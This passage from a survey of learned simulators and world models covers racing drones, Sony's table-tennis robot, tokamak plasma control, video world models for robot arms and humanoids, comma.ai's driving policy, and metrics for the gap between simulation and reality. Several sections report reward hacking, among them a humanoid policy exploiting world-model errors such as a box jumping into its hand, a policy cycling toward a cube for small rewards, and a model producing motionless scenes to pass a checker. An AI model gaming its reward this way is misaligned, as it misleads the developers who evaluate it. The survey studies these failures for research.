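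| Policy | Average time, simulated | Average time, real | Completed, simulated | Completed, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M16 | 17.6 s | 16.6 s | 94% | 1 of 4 |
| M17 | 18.0 s | 17.3 s | 86% | 5 of 7 |
| M18 | 20.1 s | 18.8 s | 86% | 8 of 12 |
| M19 | 20.2 s | 19.6 s | 100% | 5 of 7 |
| M22 | 22.2 s | 22.0 s | 98% | 7 of 9 |
| M23 | 23.8 s | 23.7 s | 100% | 38 of 43 |

The simulator ranked the six policies correctly by speed and predicted their times to within about 7%. It was much worse at predicting crashes. M16 was safer than M17 and M18 in simulation but finished only one of its four real flights. Four flights are too few to be sure that M16 was the least safe. A simulator's accuracy on one property of a policy therefore doesn't guarantee its accuracy on another.

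Bahnam and colleagues attribute the difference to vision. In the simulator, the policy is given the drone's exact position, while the real drone has to estimate its position from blurred images. During fast flight, hard turns and vibration also pushed the motion sensor past its limit of 16 times the force of gravity, after which its readings were badly wrong. Both of M17's crashes happened this way. The simulator did not include this sensor failure, so the policies could not learn to avoid it.

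The team solved the sensor problem by having the drone use the physics model's predicted acceleration whenever the measured acceleration differed too much from it. M17 finished two of four flights without this fix and all three flights with it.

Another problem was that an early policy switched its motors almost constantly between minimum and maximum power, which overheated the real motors. The team added a penalty to the reward for large changes in the motor commands. This failure involved both prediction and value, because the simulator did not model heat and the reward did not count damage to the motors. The engineers noticed it because they were flying real drones.

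MonoRace also entered a race with four autonomous drones on the track at once. It could not detect other aircraft, and it flew into another team's drone and came third.

### Ace and the opponent who looks for errors

A table-tennis player can choose shots that an opponent handles badly, whereas a racetrack stays the same from lap to lap. Sony AI's robot Ace has an arm with eight joints, nine cameras that track the ball and three sensors that measure its spin. In matches under official rules in April 2025, it beat three of five elite players and lost to both professionals. Sony AI (2026) reports that in December 2025 Ace beat two more elite players and one of two professionals.

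Between February and April 2026, Ace played eight professionals with current or recent world rankings. According to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), it beat seven of them in at least one match. External umpires were present for matches against four of the eight, and Ace beat each of those four at least once. Those four included Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th among women, and Miu Hirano, a former world number five. Hirano estimated that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

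Ace's policy trained entirely in simulation, on rallies that started from recorded human shots. *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis* (Conti, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the three models that predict the ball's motion.

The equations for the ball's flight include gravity, drag and the Magnus force, which makes a spinning ball curve. Most researchers use a 2011 model in which the coefficients for drag and the Magnus force are constant. Conti and colleagues let both coefficients vary with the ball's speed and spin. At 17.5 meters per second, for example, their drag coefficient ranges from 0.37 to 0.51 depending on spin, compared with 0.55 for a slow ball.

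A formula for an idealized bounce gives the ball's speed and spin after it hits the table. Conti and colleagues added the effect of the ball buckling in hard impacts, plus a small correction fitted to recorded bounces.

*Contact with the racket.* This is the hardest part, because the rubber has several layers and behaves differently across its surface. A formula with five fitted numbers makes a first prediction. A neural network then corrects it, using the ball's speed and spin relative to the racket and the point of impact:

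$$\hat y(x)=y_{\text{physics}}(x)+\beta(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

x describes the impact, Δ is the network's correction, and β is a number between 0 and 1. β is close to 1 for impacts similar to those in the training data and shrinks as impacts become less familiar, until the simulator uses only the physics formula. MOPO and MOReL handle unfamiliar situations by penalizing the policy for entering them. Ace's simulator can still include such situations because the physics formula gives a tolerable prediction, a fallback that a fully learned model lacks.

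Conti and colleagues tested the models on recordings from 277 games, with about 58,000 flights, 25,000 table bounces and 11,000 hits by the robot's racket. They used the models to predict where the ball would land after each hit. The median error was 0.15 meters, compared with 0.37 meters for the 2011 model. They say this improvement allows the robot to aim the ball rather than merely return it. A quarter of the predictions were still off by about 0.25 meters or more.

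The improvement over Ace's earlier models was smaller than the 59%, because those models were already better than the 2011 standard. The typical position error in flight was 15.8 millimeters for the 2011 model, 9.7 for Ace's earlier model and 8.1 for the new one. The new racket model cut the median errors in speed and spin by more than 40% compared with both predecessors. Some of that reduction may be due to different equipment and players, because the team had fitted the earlier Ace model to other matches.

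Such errors matter more in a match than in practice. Suppose Ace's simulator is right about 99% of the shots people usually play, and Ace misses the rest. Ace would miss one shot in a hundred in a friendly rally, but an opponent who discovers the weakness can play that shot at every opportunity. The relevant number is then the largest error that an opponent can bring about, rather than the average error. This largest error is close to the worst-case error δ in the simulation lemma. Training led the policy to the model's errors in the earlier examples, and in table tennis an opponent can do so on purpose.

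Opponents can exploit only some errors. The measurements of drag on slow balls are noisy, for example, but Conti and colleagues judge that nobody can exploit this error, because drag hardly affects a slow ball's path.

Skilled opponents also supply the data needed to correct the errors they expose. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports that the team's model overestimated the drag on very fast shots, a problem that weaker players had never hit the ball hard enough to reveal. Because of such errors, some smashes that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. Like MuZero, the robot improved in small steps. Each improvement to the simulator made it more competitive, which led to faster rallies and data on faster shots.

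The rules of table tennis decide who wins, but Sony AI's engineers still had to design the reward for training. As opponents improved and Ace had less time to react, they added a term that rewarded moving early to where it would hit the ball. They also defined nine skills for the policy to learn, combining three directions with three kinds of spin. Ace still learned to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than human players do. The engineers did not want this habit, and they suspect it makes Ace's shots less varied.

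The team searched in simulation for serves with high speed and spin, then tried them on the real robot and discarded those that failed. Fewer failed once the simulation varied how the robot tossed the ball.

It is unclear how much of Ace's progress since April 2025 came from better ball models, because Ace also got stronger motors, lighter parts, faster ball detection and larger networks over that period.

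### Fusion plasma and a simulator learned from old experiments

The simulators for Swift and Ace were built mostly from physics, but parts of fusion research have no suitable physics simulator. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atomic nuclei can fuse and release energy. Higher pressure produces more fusion but can set off a *tearing instability*, in which the magnetic surfaces that hold the plasma break. The plasma may then collapse within a fraction of a second. In ITER, a large tokamak under construction, even a few such collapses could cause permanent damage.

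Calculating from first principles whether a plasma is about to tear takes far too long for real-time control. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, instead used a network trained on past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. From the current state of the plasma and the controller's next action, it predicts the pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. The controller trained against this network. It could change the power of the particle beams that heat the plasma and one aspect of the plasma's shape. Its reward was

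$$R=\begin{cases}\beta_N & \text{if } T<k\\ k-T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where β_N is the predicted pressure on a standard scale, T is the predicted likelihood of tearing, and k is the highest likelihood the designers would accept. Below k, more pressure earns more reward. Above it, the reward turns negative.

In this reward, a trained network produces T and people choose k. T forecasts an event that instruments can detect, so later experiments can show whether the forecast was right. No measurement can determine k, which expresses how much risk is worth taking for more pressure.

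Seo and colleagues then ran the controller on the real machine. A conventional controller had kept the plasma stable at a pressure of 1.7, but at 2.3 the plasma tore after 2.6 seconds and collapsed half a second later. The learned controller with k = 0.5 kept the plasma stable to the planned end and performed better over the whole run than the conventional controller had at 1.7. With k = 0.7, the plasma also lasted to the planned end, though at a higher estimated risk.

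The most cautious setting, k = 0.2, failed when an instability occurred after 5.5 seconds. The network would have forecast it 300 milliseconds before the collapse, and the controller was already trying to reduce the beam power. But the power had reached a minimum that the operators had set for another reason. The prediction was good enough, but because the training had not included this minimum, the controller had learned to rely on an action it could not take on the real machine.

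Seo and colleagues also report that the estimated likelihood of tearing stayed below the threshold in the successful run with k = 0.5. This is weaker evidence than the fact that the plasma survived, because the estimate comes from the same network that was used to train the controller, so it would not reveal any error in the network that the controller had learned to exploit. The experiment included only a few runs, so it shows that the approach can work, but not how often.

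In a later experiment, *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) used a learned model to choose heating settings between runs, updating its choices after each result. The method avoided tearing in 4 of 8 runs at DIII-D, compared with 14 of 61 (23%) similar past experiments in which people chose the settings. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because if the method made no difference, at least four of eight runs would still avoid tearing about 9% of the time.

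In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) address the difference between clean training data and the data a controller receives in operation, a problem Swift's team also faced. They trained a model of the plasma's behavior on about 16,000 past runs at DIII-D. The best measurements of those runs come from careful analysis afterwards, but a controller has to act on quick, noisy estimates. A model trained directly on the noisy estimates did not work, so they used the clean measurements for the simulation and trained a second network to convert them into the noisy estimates the controller would have received at the time. They trained the controller on these converted estimates.

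For each simulated run, they also drew one of 25 learned models at random, so the controller had to do well under all of them. This serves a similar purpose to MonoRace's random variations, but the range comes from disagreement among the models instead of percentages chosen by an engineer. Sonker and colleagues report that tests on the real machine show the method is feasible. The recordings cover more than a decade, during which DIII-D's sensors and walls changed, so some of them don't reflect the machine as it is now.

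### Why these policies could surpass people

The drone and table-tennis policies are "beyond human judgment" in the easiest sense, because people can't match their performance but can see who won. In fusion, people also can't predict the result, but instruments still show whether the plasma tore. Engineers, rather than a learned model, defined success in all of these cases. They wrote the rewards and revised them when they disliked the results, as they did when MonoRace's motors overheated.

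The tasks were also narrow, which is part of why modest amounts of data were enough. Swift learned one track, Ace's racket model fits one combination of rubber, blade and ball, and the plasma controllers learned from one machine. Fifty seconds of flight can cover most of what happens on a 75-meter lap, but not most of what a delivery drone would encounter in a city.

Finally, the teams could test their policies in reality and correct the simulator in the situations those policies reached. Bahnam and colleagues flew their six policies 82 times, and the worst outcome was a broken drone. Ace lost points when it made mistakes. Fusion researchers get far fewer attempts, so they have less evidence. Developers could not find a simulator's errors this way for a task in which a single failure would be unacceptable or nobody could recognize a failure.

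## Robots and cars trained inside learned video models

The simulators for the racing drones and the table-tennis robot started from equations, and learned components corrected for what the equations missed. Many everyday tasks, such as folding a towel, have no simple equations to start from. A robot that works from camera images also needs a simulator that shows what the scene will look like. Several teams therefore use a neural network to generate everything the robot sees, so the simulated physics comes entirely from what the network has learned from video.

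### How a video model becomes a practice environment

Jiang and colleagues built WoVR on Wan2.2, a video generator with 5 billion parameters. Such generators normally work from a text description. WoVR's takes the robot's movements instead, and further training on recordings of the robot taught it to predict what the camera would show if the arm moved that way. A practice run has five steps:

1. The run starts from a recorded camera image.
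2. The policy looks at the image and a written instruction and outputs the next eight movements.
3. The world model generates eight new frames from those movements, the four latest frames and the first frame of the run.
4. A separate image classifier looks for success. The reward is 1 if it puts the probability of success at 50% or more, and 0 otherwise.
5. The newest frame becomes the policy's next view, and the loop repeats until the task succeeds or time runs out.

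The algorithm then compares several runs and reinforces the better ones, as in GroundedDream.

Jiang and colleagues keep the first frame in the model's input because it fixes the layout of the scene. Without it, objects drifted or disappeared in long rollouts, and after 512 frames a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images was twice as high. They also add a little noise to the recent frames during training, so the model learns to continue from imperfect images such as its own.

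The video model doesn't measure success, so the reward depends on the classifier, which was trained on labeled images of finished tasks. Jiang and colleagues also tried a larger model that rates progress from 0 to 10. It sped up early training, but the final policies were about equally good and the rollouts took three times as long.

Neither scorer can detect whether a generated image matches what would really happen. If the world model shows a banana on the plate after a missed grasp, even a perfect classifier will label the attempt a success.

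### Starting near the difficult moment

Many attempts fail in one brief moment, for example when the gripper closes. A rollout from the beginning of the task generates many uneventful steps before that moment, and by then the generated scene may already be wrong. Jiang and colleagues therefore start some rollouts from recorded images taken shortly before the point where the initial policy tends to fail.

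By the overlap argument from the simulation lemma, with an error of 1% per step, starting at step 40 of a 50-step task reduces the largest possible error in the predicted success rate from about 40 percentage points to about 10. But the method needs real images of the critical moment, so it can't help with situations that no robot has reached yet.

WoVR also retrains its world model once. Jiang and colleagues trained the first version on 1,500 attempts by the starting policy. After a first stage of policy training, they recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, retrained the world model and continued. They tested the method on four groups of ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark. LIBERO's physics simulator stands in for the real world. The table shows average success for policies that began with either one demonstration per task or the full set.

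| Training | One demonstration per task | All demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 88.1% |
| Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO | 44.6% | 89.7% |
| WMPO, an earlier world-model method | 50.9% | 92.4% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% |

The last three methods were each allowed 2,500 attempts in LIBERO per group of tasks. That is very little for ordinary reinforcement learning, but a world model trained on those attempts can supply as much further practice as the available computing power allows. On the group with the longest tasks, WMPO did not improve on the one-demonstration policy (13.8%), while WoVR reached 35.8%.

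Further tests on two of the groups separate the effects of WoVR's parts. A world model trained on 1,500 attempts by the starting policy led to 75.8% success. Another 1,000 attempts by the same policy raised this to 77.5%, while 1,000 attempts by the improved policy raised it to 82.5%, a gain about four times as large. The full system without the starts near critical moments reached 79.7%. Before the refit, success inside the world model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. Afterwards, the two were closer.

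Jiang and colleagues then tried WoVR on two real arms, with three tasks per arm and 30 trials per task. On a Franka Panda, average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0%. On an AgileX Piper, whose position readings are noisier, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%. The largest gain was in putting a banana on a plate, where successes rose from 11 to 26. Successes in folding a towel rose from 3 to 6, which could easily be chance. Much of the improvement was in aim and timing. Before training, for example, the Franka often carried bread to the toaster and then failed to let go of it.

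Jiang and colleagues left refitting out of the real-robot tests to save time. They instead trained the world models on attempts by several versions of the policy, saved at different points in its imitation training, so that the recordings would cover more varied behavior. The gains on real arms are therefore evidence for practice inside a video model, but the evidence for refitting comes only from LIBERO.

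### A box that jumped into a robot's hand

WoVR's policies start close to sensible behavior because they are initialized from human demonstrations. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained policies from scratch inside video models, with nothing to keep them close to what people had done. In their hardest task, a Unitree G1 humanoid must grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. The world model has 1.4 billion parameters and initially learned from 16.5 hours of unstructured play with the robot.

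The policy found at least two ways to get the reward without grasping anything. In one, it moved the hand into a lifting pose and the simulated box jumped into its grip, possibly because a hand in that pose was usually holding a box in the recordings. In the other, the hand pulled the box toward itself from a distance, with what Amigo and colleagues call an "invisible force".

To repair the model, the team ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded what happened and retrained the world model on everything collected so far. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of recordings in all. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset also controlled the simulated robot and noted where the predictions went wrong, and the team recorded more real data for those situations.

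Neither trick works any longer in the predicted videos that Amigo and colleagues show from the repaired model. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 tries, compared with 7 of 10 for a policy trained only to imitate demonstrations. The repaired model was therefore good enough to learn from, but these trials don't show that training in it works better than imitation.

Xu and colleagues found that a policy's own failures are not always the best data for repairing a model. They retrained one copy of a model on 140 failures by a policy and another on 140 failures made by altering successful demonstrations partway through. The gap between the model's average values for successes and failures grew from 0.002 to 0.014 with the policy's failures and to 0.124 with the altered demonstrations. The comparison favors the altered demonstrations because the test cases were of the same kind. Still,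 an altered demonstration shares its beginning with a success, which may make it easier for a model to learn which movement caused the failure. The G1 recordings had another advantage because they came from the policies that were exploiting the model.

The training algorithm also affected the G1 result. Amigo and colleagues used the large video model to predict scenes and a second, much smaller model to calculate how a change in movement would change the reward. A policy trained in the same world model with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards alone, succeeded in only 1 of 10 real tries. When the small model was used for both jobs, no tries succeeded. Its predictions were "confidently wrong", meaning that they varied far too little for the size of their errors.

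In a second task, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a soccer goal. The policy trained in the world model went beyond its demonstrations. When the cube was out of sight, it backed up to the goal and turned in a full circle to look for the cube, while the imitating policy walked backward. The policy trained in the world model scored in 9 of 10 attempts. The imitating policy stopped short of the goal every time, although the team counted 6 of its 10 attempts as successes for getting close.

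The same task produced a clear case of reward hacking. The reward was 1 for a frame that looked like part of a demonstration and 10 for a frame with the cube in the goal. In short rollouts, PPO learned to repeatedly approach the cube and back away, collecting the small rewards. More recordings could remove the jumping box, but fixing the reward hacking required changing the reward or the length of the rollouts.

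### Discounting doubtful successes

Repairing a world model takes time on a real robot. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the model as it is and reduce the reward when a prediction looks unreliable. For each run of eight generated frames, a second network estimates a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, and the reward R becomes

$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R$$

where α sets the strength of the discount. Chen and colleagues trained this detector by replaying recorded movements in the world model and comparing the predicted frames with the real ones. The comparison covers the content of the images, the distances in the scene and the motion of objects, plus a general measure of image quality. During policy training no real frames exist for comparison, so the detector has to estimate the score from the generated frames and the movements.

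On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.94 on 50 clips, 18 of which people had judged to be hallucinated. Image quality alone scored 0.31, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the accurate ones. A developer who judges a world model by how sharp its videos look could be badly misled.

The discount is mild. With α = 0.3, the value used in the main experiments, a predicted success with the highest possible hallucination score still gets a reward of 0.7, while an accurately predicted failure gets 0. If one rollout in a group shows a false success and the rest show true failures, training still reinforces the false success. The discount can only rank believable successes above doubtful ones. MOPO instead subtracts its penalty from the reward, which can make the reward negative.

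On three groups of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%, while WoVR without refitting reached 60.9%. Almost all of the difference between the two methods came from one group, where the discount added 8 points. In another group, the discount lowered success by 2.4 points. That group did better with α = 1, at 66.2%, but finding this out required success rates from outside the world model. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar problem for methods that reject doubtful rollouts altogether, where a strict threshold discards useful practice and a loose one lets in situations the model cannot predict.

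### How much the world model matters

Two other experiments trained policies in two versions of a world model and compared the policies on real robots. Liu and colleagues trained both versions on the same 80 recordings per task, but aligned only one with the robot's physical dynamics. GroundedDream raised the starting policy's success rate by 20 percentage points, 12 of which depended on that alignment. The table compares these results with the real-robot results above. Its middle column shows WMPO for the two arms, WoVR for the humanoid and the unaligned world model for GroundedDream.

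| New method and robot | Starting policy | Comparison method | New method | Trials per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR, Franka arm | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% | 30 |
| WoVR, Piper arm | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% | 30 |
| HaWMPO, G1 humanoid | 67.5% | 72.5% | 80.0% | 20 |
| GroundedDream | 31.0% | 39.0% | 51.0% | 50 |

Even the weaker methods improved on the starting policy, so a world model can be useful despite having exploitable errors. The humanoid's results are the least certain because they cover only two tasks, and the gain from 67.5% to 80.0% is five more successes in 40 trials. In each row, the new method's developers ran the comparison themselves.

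The second experiment, *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026), repaired a world model using simulated examples of what different actions lead to. Policies trained in the original model succeeded in 46.0% of real trials, and policies trained in the repaired model in 76.5%. The gain was largest in a scene that required two steps in a row, where success rose from 14% to 62%. The design was stricter than the first experiment's, with 50 trials in each of four scenes, the same object placements for both policies, and an operator who did not know which policy was running.

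### A driving policy that read its simulator's flaws

comma.ai develops openpilot, open-source software that helps to drive ordinary cars while a person supervises. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe how the company trains its driving policies in simulation.

Simulation is necessary because a policy that only imitates recorded driving never learns to correct its own mistakes. Human drivers rarely drift toward the edge of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. Goff and colleagues compared a policy trained only by imitation with two policies trained in simulators. The imitating policy predicted human driving paths most accurately, but it settled into a good lane position in only 5 of 24 test scenarios, while the simulator-trained policies did so in all 24.

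The older simulator makes new views from real video. It estimates the distance to everything in an image and then redraws the scene as it would look from, say, half a meter to the left. This leaves distortions, such as smeared edges and wrong reflections, which grow as the simulated car moves away from the path of the real one. The distortions revealed how far the car had strayed and therefore which way to steer, so the policy learned to rely on them and could steer correctly without using the image of the road. Real roads have no such distortions, so this method doesn't work there.

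Goff and colleagues countered this with an information bottleneck. During training, they add noise to the output of the image-processing network until only about 700 bits get through, roughly equivalent to 90 characters of plain text. The position of the lane fits within that limit, but subtle distortions are more likely to be lost. They also use domain randomization, varying conditions such as steering delay and wind.

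The other countermeasure was to replace the simulator with a learned world model, which generates the next frames from two seconds of past video and the car's movements. It also receives one second of real video from a few seconds later in the same drive. If the policy has drifted left, the world model must generate frames and a driving plan that lead back to where the human driver went. The company's blog post of the same name, *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, explains that a model given only the past does not recover from such errors.

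The policy does not receive the later video. It learns to output the same steering as the plan, so its training signal is a target action rather than a reward.

In simulated tests, the policy trained this way did about as well as the one trained in the older simulator, completing 19 of 20 lane changes compared with 20 of 20. Goff and colleagues then gave both policies to 500 users for about two months. Drivers had the system switched on for 52.5% of the distance with the world-model policy and 48.1% with the other. This is good evidence, from about 40,000 trips, that the policy works on real roads, but weaker evidence about safety, since it measures only how much people used the system. Both policies controlled only the steering, while a conventional cruise control handled the speed.

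In 2026 the company released a version of openpilot whose driving policy learned entirely from video and plans generated by a world model. The announcement, *openpilot 0.11*, describes a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving, compared with 500 million parameters and 400,000 minutes for the main model in the earlier paper. The older simulator could redraw scenes only within a few meters of the recorded position, so it couldn't show a car speeding up from a stop when the recorded car had been cruising. Policies trained in it did not reliably reach a reasonable speed on the highway. The new policy does so much more confidently.

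The company also expects that a policy won't cheat if it is smaller than its simulator. But the Doom controller and the G1 policy were both far smaller than their world models, and both found exploits. A better reason for optimism is that comma.ai's policy has no reward to maximize. An error in the world model can harm its training only by distorting the plan or by revealing the plan to the policy, as the old distortions did.

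The right answer at every moment comes from what a human driver did next, which also limits what the case can show about supervision beyond human judgment. openpilot is strong evidence that behavior learned in a generated world can transfer to the real one, but the policy learns to drive like people, and its training provides no way to tell whether another way of driving would be better.

### Conditions that made success easier

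Most of the robot policies started out weak. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), training with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. Success on three of the tasks started between 22% and 33%, while the fourth started at 95% and had only 5 points left to gain. WoVR's average gain in LIBERO likewise shrank from 29 points to 8 when the starting policy had been trained on all the demonstrations. But a weak start also makes accurate feedback harder to give, because ordinary world models overestimate success most for weak policies, as Liu and colleagues and *DreamTrue* (2026) both found.

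The tasks were also short. At the recording rate, the Franka had at most 16 seconds per attempt and the Piper about 22. The G1 practiced in rollouts of 6.4 seconds, and openpilot's world model generates at most seven seconds at a time. Errors would have far more time to build up in an hour-long task, and starting near the difficult moment works only if someone knows where that moment is.

Many of the success rates are rough because they come from so few trials. Eight successes in ten tries are compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 97%. Testing each policy hundreds of times would narrow the range, but this is slow because an operator has to put the objects back after every attempt.

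Finally, people could see whether a robot had succeeded, so they could label images for the reward classifiers and count successes on the real robots. They could also catch an exploit like the jumping box by watching the real robot and seeing that its hand was empty.

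## Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

A developer who wants to rely on a world model to evaluate robot policies needs to know how accurate its evaluations are. The usual method is to measure how often each of several trained policies succeeds on a real robot and in the world model, then compare the two sets of success rates. Engineers call the difference the *reality gap* or *sim-to-real gap*. They summarize it with several metrics, and a world model can do well on one and badly on another.

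### Measures of agreement

Suppose a developer tests K policies. Policy i succeeds at a rate s_i in reality and at a rate ŝ_i in the world model.

- The *mean absolute gap* is the average size of the difference between ŝ_i and s_i, in percentage points.
- The *bias* is the same average with the signs left in, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A positive bias means that the world model overestimates success.
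- *Pearson correlation*, written r, measures how closely the pairs of success rates follow a straight rising line. It is 1 for a perfect line and 0 for no linear relation.
- *Rank correlation* looks only at the order. Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's τ takes the pairs of policies in the right order, subtracts the pairs in the wrong order and divides by the number of pairs (ties need a small correction).
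- The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, measures how costly the ranking errors are.

MMRV comes from SIMPLER, a 2024 project by Li and colleagues that tested real robots' policies in ordinary physics simulators. For each policy, it takes the worst ranking error involving that policy, where the size of an error is the real difference between the two policies that the model put in the wrong order. It then averages over the policies:

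$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j\neq i}\;|s_i-s_j|\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{the model misorders } i \text{ and } j]$$

The last factor is 1 if the model puts two policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A wrong order therefore adds little when the policies are nearly equal, and more as the gap between them grows.

Take three invented policies:

| Policy | Success in reality | Success in the world model |
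|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% |
| B | 70% | 85% |
| C | 40% | 50% |

The model misorders only A and B, whose real success rates differ by 0.10. A developer who picks the policy with the highest score in the model therefore gets B instead of A, the best policy, and loses 10 percentage points of real success. Two of the metrics look good despite this error. The Pearson correlation is about 0.87, and MMRV, for which 0 is perfect, is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.067. The rank correlations reflect the error more clearly, with a ρ of 0.5 and a τ of 0.33. The mean absolute gap is 10 points and the bias is +6.7 points.

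Correlation also depends heavily on which policies the developer includes. Adding a fourth policy that succeeds 5% of the time both in reality and in the model raises r from 0.87 to 0.97 and lowers MMRV to 0.05, even though the world model is unchanged and still ranks B first. A developer can therefore raise the correlation by including a policy so bad that its failure is easy to predict.

A perfect correlation doesn't guarantee accurate success rates either. A world model that halves every success rate would give A, B and C scores of 40%, 35% and 20%. Its r would be 1 and its MMRV 0, but its mean absolute gap would be almost 32 points. It would still identify the best policy, but would be useless for deciding whether that policy is reliable enough to deploy.

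MMRV is the measure closest to the theorems, which also concern the size of reversals. It covers only tested pairs of policies, so even if it is 0 on six policies, the reversed pair from the inversion theorem may be one that was not tested.

### Image quality measures something else

Developers of video models usually report how closely the predicted images resemble the real ones. PSNR, in decibels, is based on the squared difference between pixels. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. LPIPS compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the two images. Developers can compute these scores from recordings, without new robot trials.

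They also average over the whole picture, most of which is background. In an image of 192 by 256 pixels, a cube 20 pixels wide covers 0.8% of the area. Whether the cube left the table determines whether the attempt succeeded, but it hardly affects an average over 49,152 pixels.

*DreamTrue* compares an early version of its model with GE-Sim 2.0, another robot world model. The early version had better image scores on PSNR (22.7 decibels against 19.9), SSIM and LPIPS. The developers then altered recorded movements so that the robot might miss or fumble, and had three people inspect the predicted videos without knowing which model had made them. The early version showed implausible interactions, such as an object rising after a missed grasp, in 48% of 160 videos, compared with 7.5% for GE-Sim 2.0. Further training with a learned scorer for such defects reduced the early version's share to 6.25%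 but raised its PSNR by only 0.4 decibels.

The two kinds of test used different movements, which is part of the problem. An image score needs a real video for comparison, which exists only for movements that a robot has carried out, but a policy in training keeps trying movements that nobody has recorded.

A predicted video can also be plausible without being accurate. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model called HF-WM partly on altered movements for which no real video existed. One of its rewards came from a language model that checked each predicted video for physical errors, such as objects passing through each other. With this reward alone, HF-WM tended to produce scenes in which almost nothing moved, or plausible motion that contradicted the robot's commands. A motionless scene can pass the check because it breaks no physical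 law. The researchers fixed this by adding a second reward for following the commands. Reward hacking can therefore occur while a world model is being trained on a learned scorer, before any policy is trained inside it.

A video model's images can also improve without making it better at evaluating policies. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) changed the part of a video model that turns compressed predictions into pictures so that it could copy details from the scene's first frame. Every image score in their main comparison improved, and the LPIPS error fell by 11% on robot setups that the model had not seen. The correlation between predicted and real success did not improve (0.51 before, 0.49 after).

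### Four recent comparisons

Tu and colleagues report some of the closest agreement with real robots. They used six general-purpose robot policies from RoboArena, a public ranking, and records of 90 real sessions in which all six attempted the same tasks. HF-WM received the first camera image of each session and the policy's recorded movements, and predicted the rest of the video. GPT-5 then judged whether the task had succeeded. On average, the predicted success rates were within 2.4 percentage points of the real ones. MMRV was 0.002, entirely because of one predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one session out of 90.

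This may be partly because HF-WM handles failures unusually well. Tu and colleagues tested several world models on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts. They had a separate network infer the robot's movements from each predicted video, then compared these with the actual commands. The best competing model's error was 60% larger on failed attempts than on successful ones, while HF-WM's was about the same on both. The successes and failures came from different collections, so other differences between them may have contributed.

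The method is limited because the policies chose their movements while looking at real camera images, and HF-WM only replayed those movements. A wrong prediction therefore couldn't influence what the policy did next, although it would in training. The movements may even reveal the outcome, since a robot that misses a cup usually reaches for it again. Replay also requires a real run of every policy, so it can validate a world model but can't reduce the number of robot trials needed.

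Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSim*, let the policies react to the predicted images. They tested eight versions of one kind of policy, with success rates from 29% to 85%, from 300 starting positions each. The reference was LIBERO, the physics simulator used to test WoVR. PrimeSim ranked all eight in the right order and was never off by more than 7 points. A second world model, based on the same video generator but trained only on recordings from LIBERO, had a correlation of 0.91 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Those numbers sound respectable, but it went wrong on the three best policies:

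| Success in LIBERO | Underestimate by the comparison model | Implied score |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 12.0 points | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 12.7 points | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 18.3 points | 66.7% |

The best policy got the lowest score of the three. The real differences are only 3 points, which could be chance over 300 attempts, so the true order is a little uncertain. Earlier studies had mostly found that world models overrate weak policies. Underrating strong ones is worse for supervision beyond human judgment, as the example of the pilot who brakes late showed.

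*DreamTrue* tested four policies on three two-armed tasks in another physics simulator, RoboTwin. It then replayed the recorded movements in the world models, and people judged the predicted videos. Of 240 attempts, 144 failed. Ctrl-World, an existing world model, showed 26 of these failures as successes and 13 of the 96 successes as failures. DreamTrue showed 12 failures as successes and 11 successes as failures. Because these errors nearly cancel in the average, it overestimated the success rate by only 0.4 points, although it was wrong about 23 attempts, or nearly one in ten. They don't cancel in training, because each false success rewards a particular sequence of movements that failed.

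Scardecchia and Yang tested three well-known robot policies, OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X, in simulation on 17 tasks and compared the results with published success rates on real robots. Many video models refine each image from noise in several passes, and developers often use fewer passes to save money. The main finding about evaluation was that this can make the results less accurate. With ten passes, the ordinary world model's results had a correlation of 0.51 with the real success rates. With two passes, the correlation fell to 0.21 and the model rated Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order.

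The correlation across tasks within each policy barely changed, so using fewer passes had mainly distorted the comparison between policies. Two world models whose compressed images were easier to predict over time kept the three policies in the right order, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. Training needs far more video than evaluation, which gives developers a strong reason to use few passes, but validating a model with ten passes provides little evidence about its accuracy in a training run that uses two.

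The headline correlations from these studies are not comparable, because each study correlates different things:

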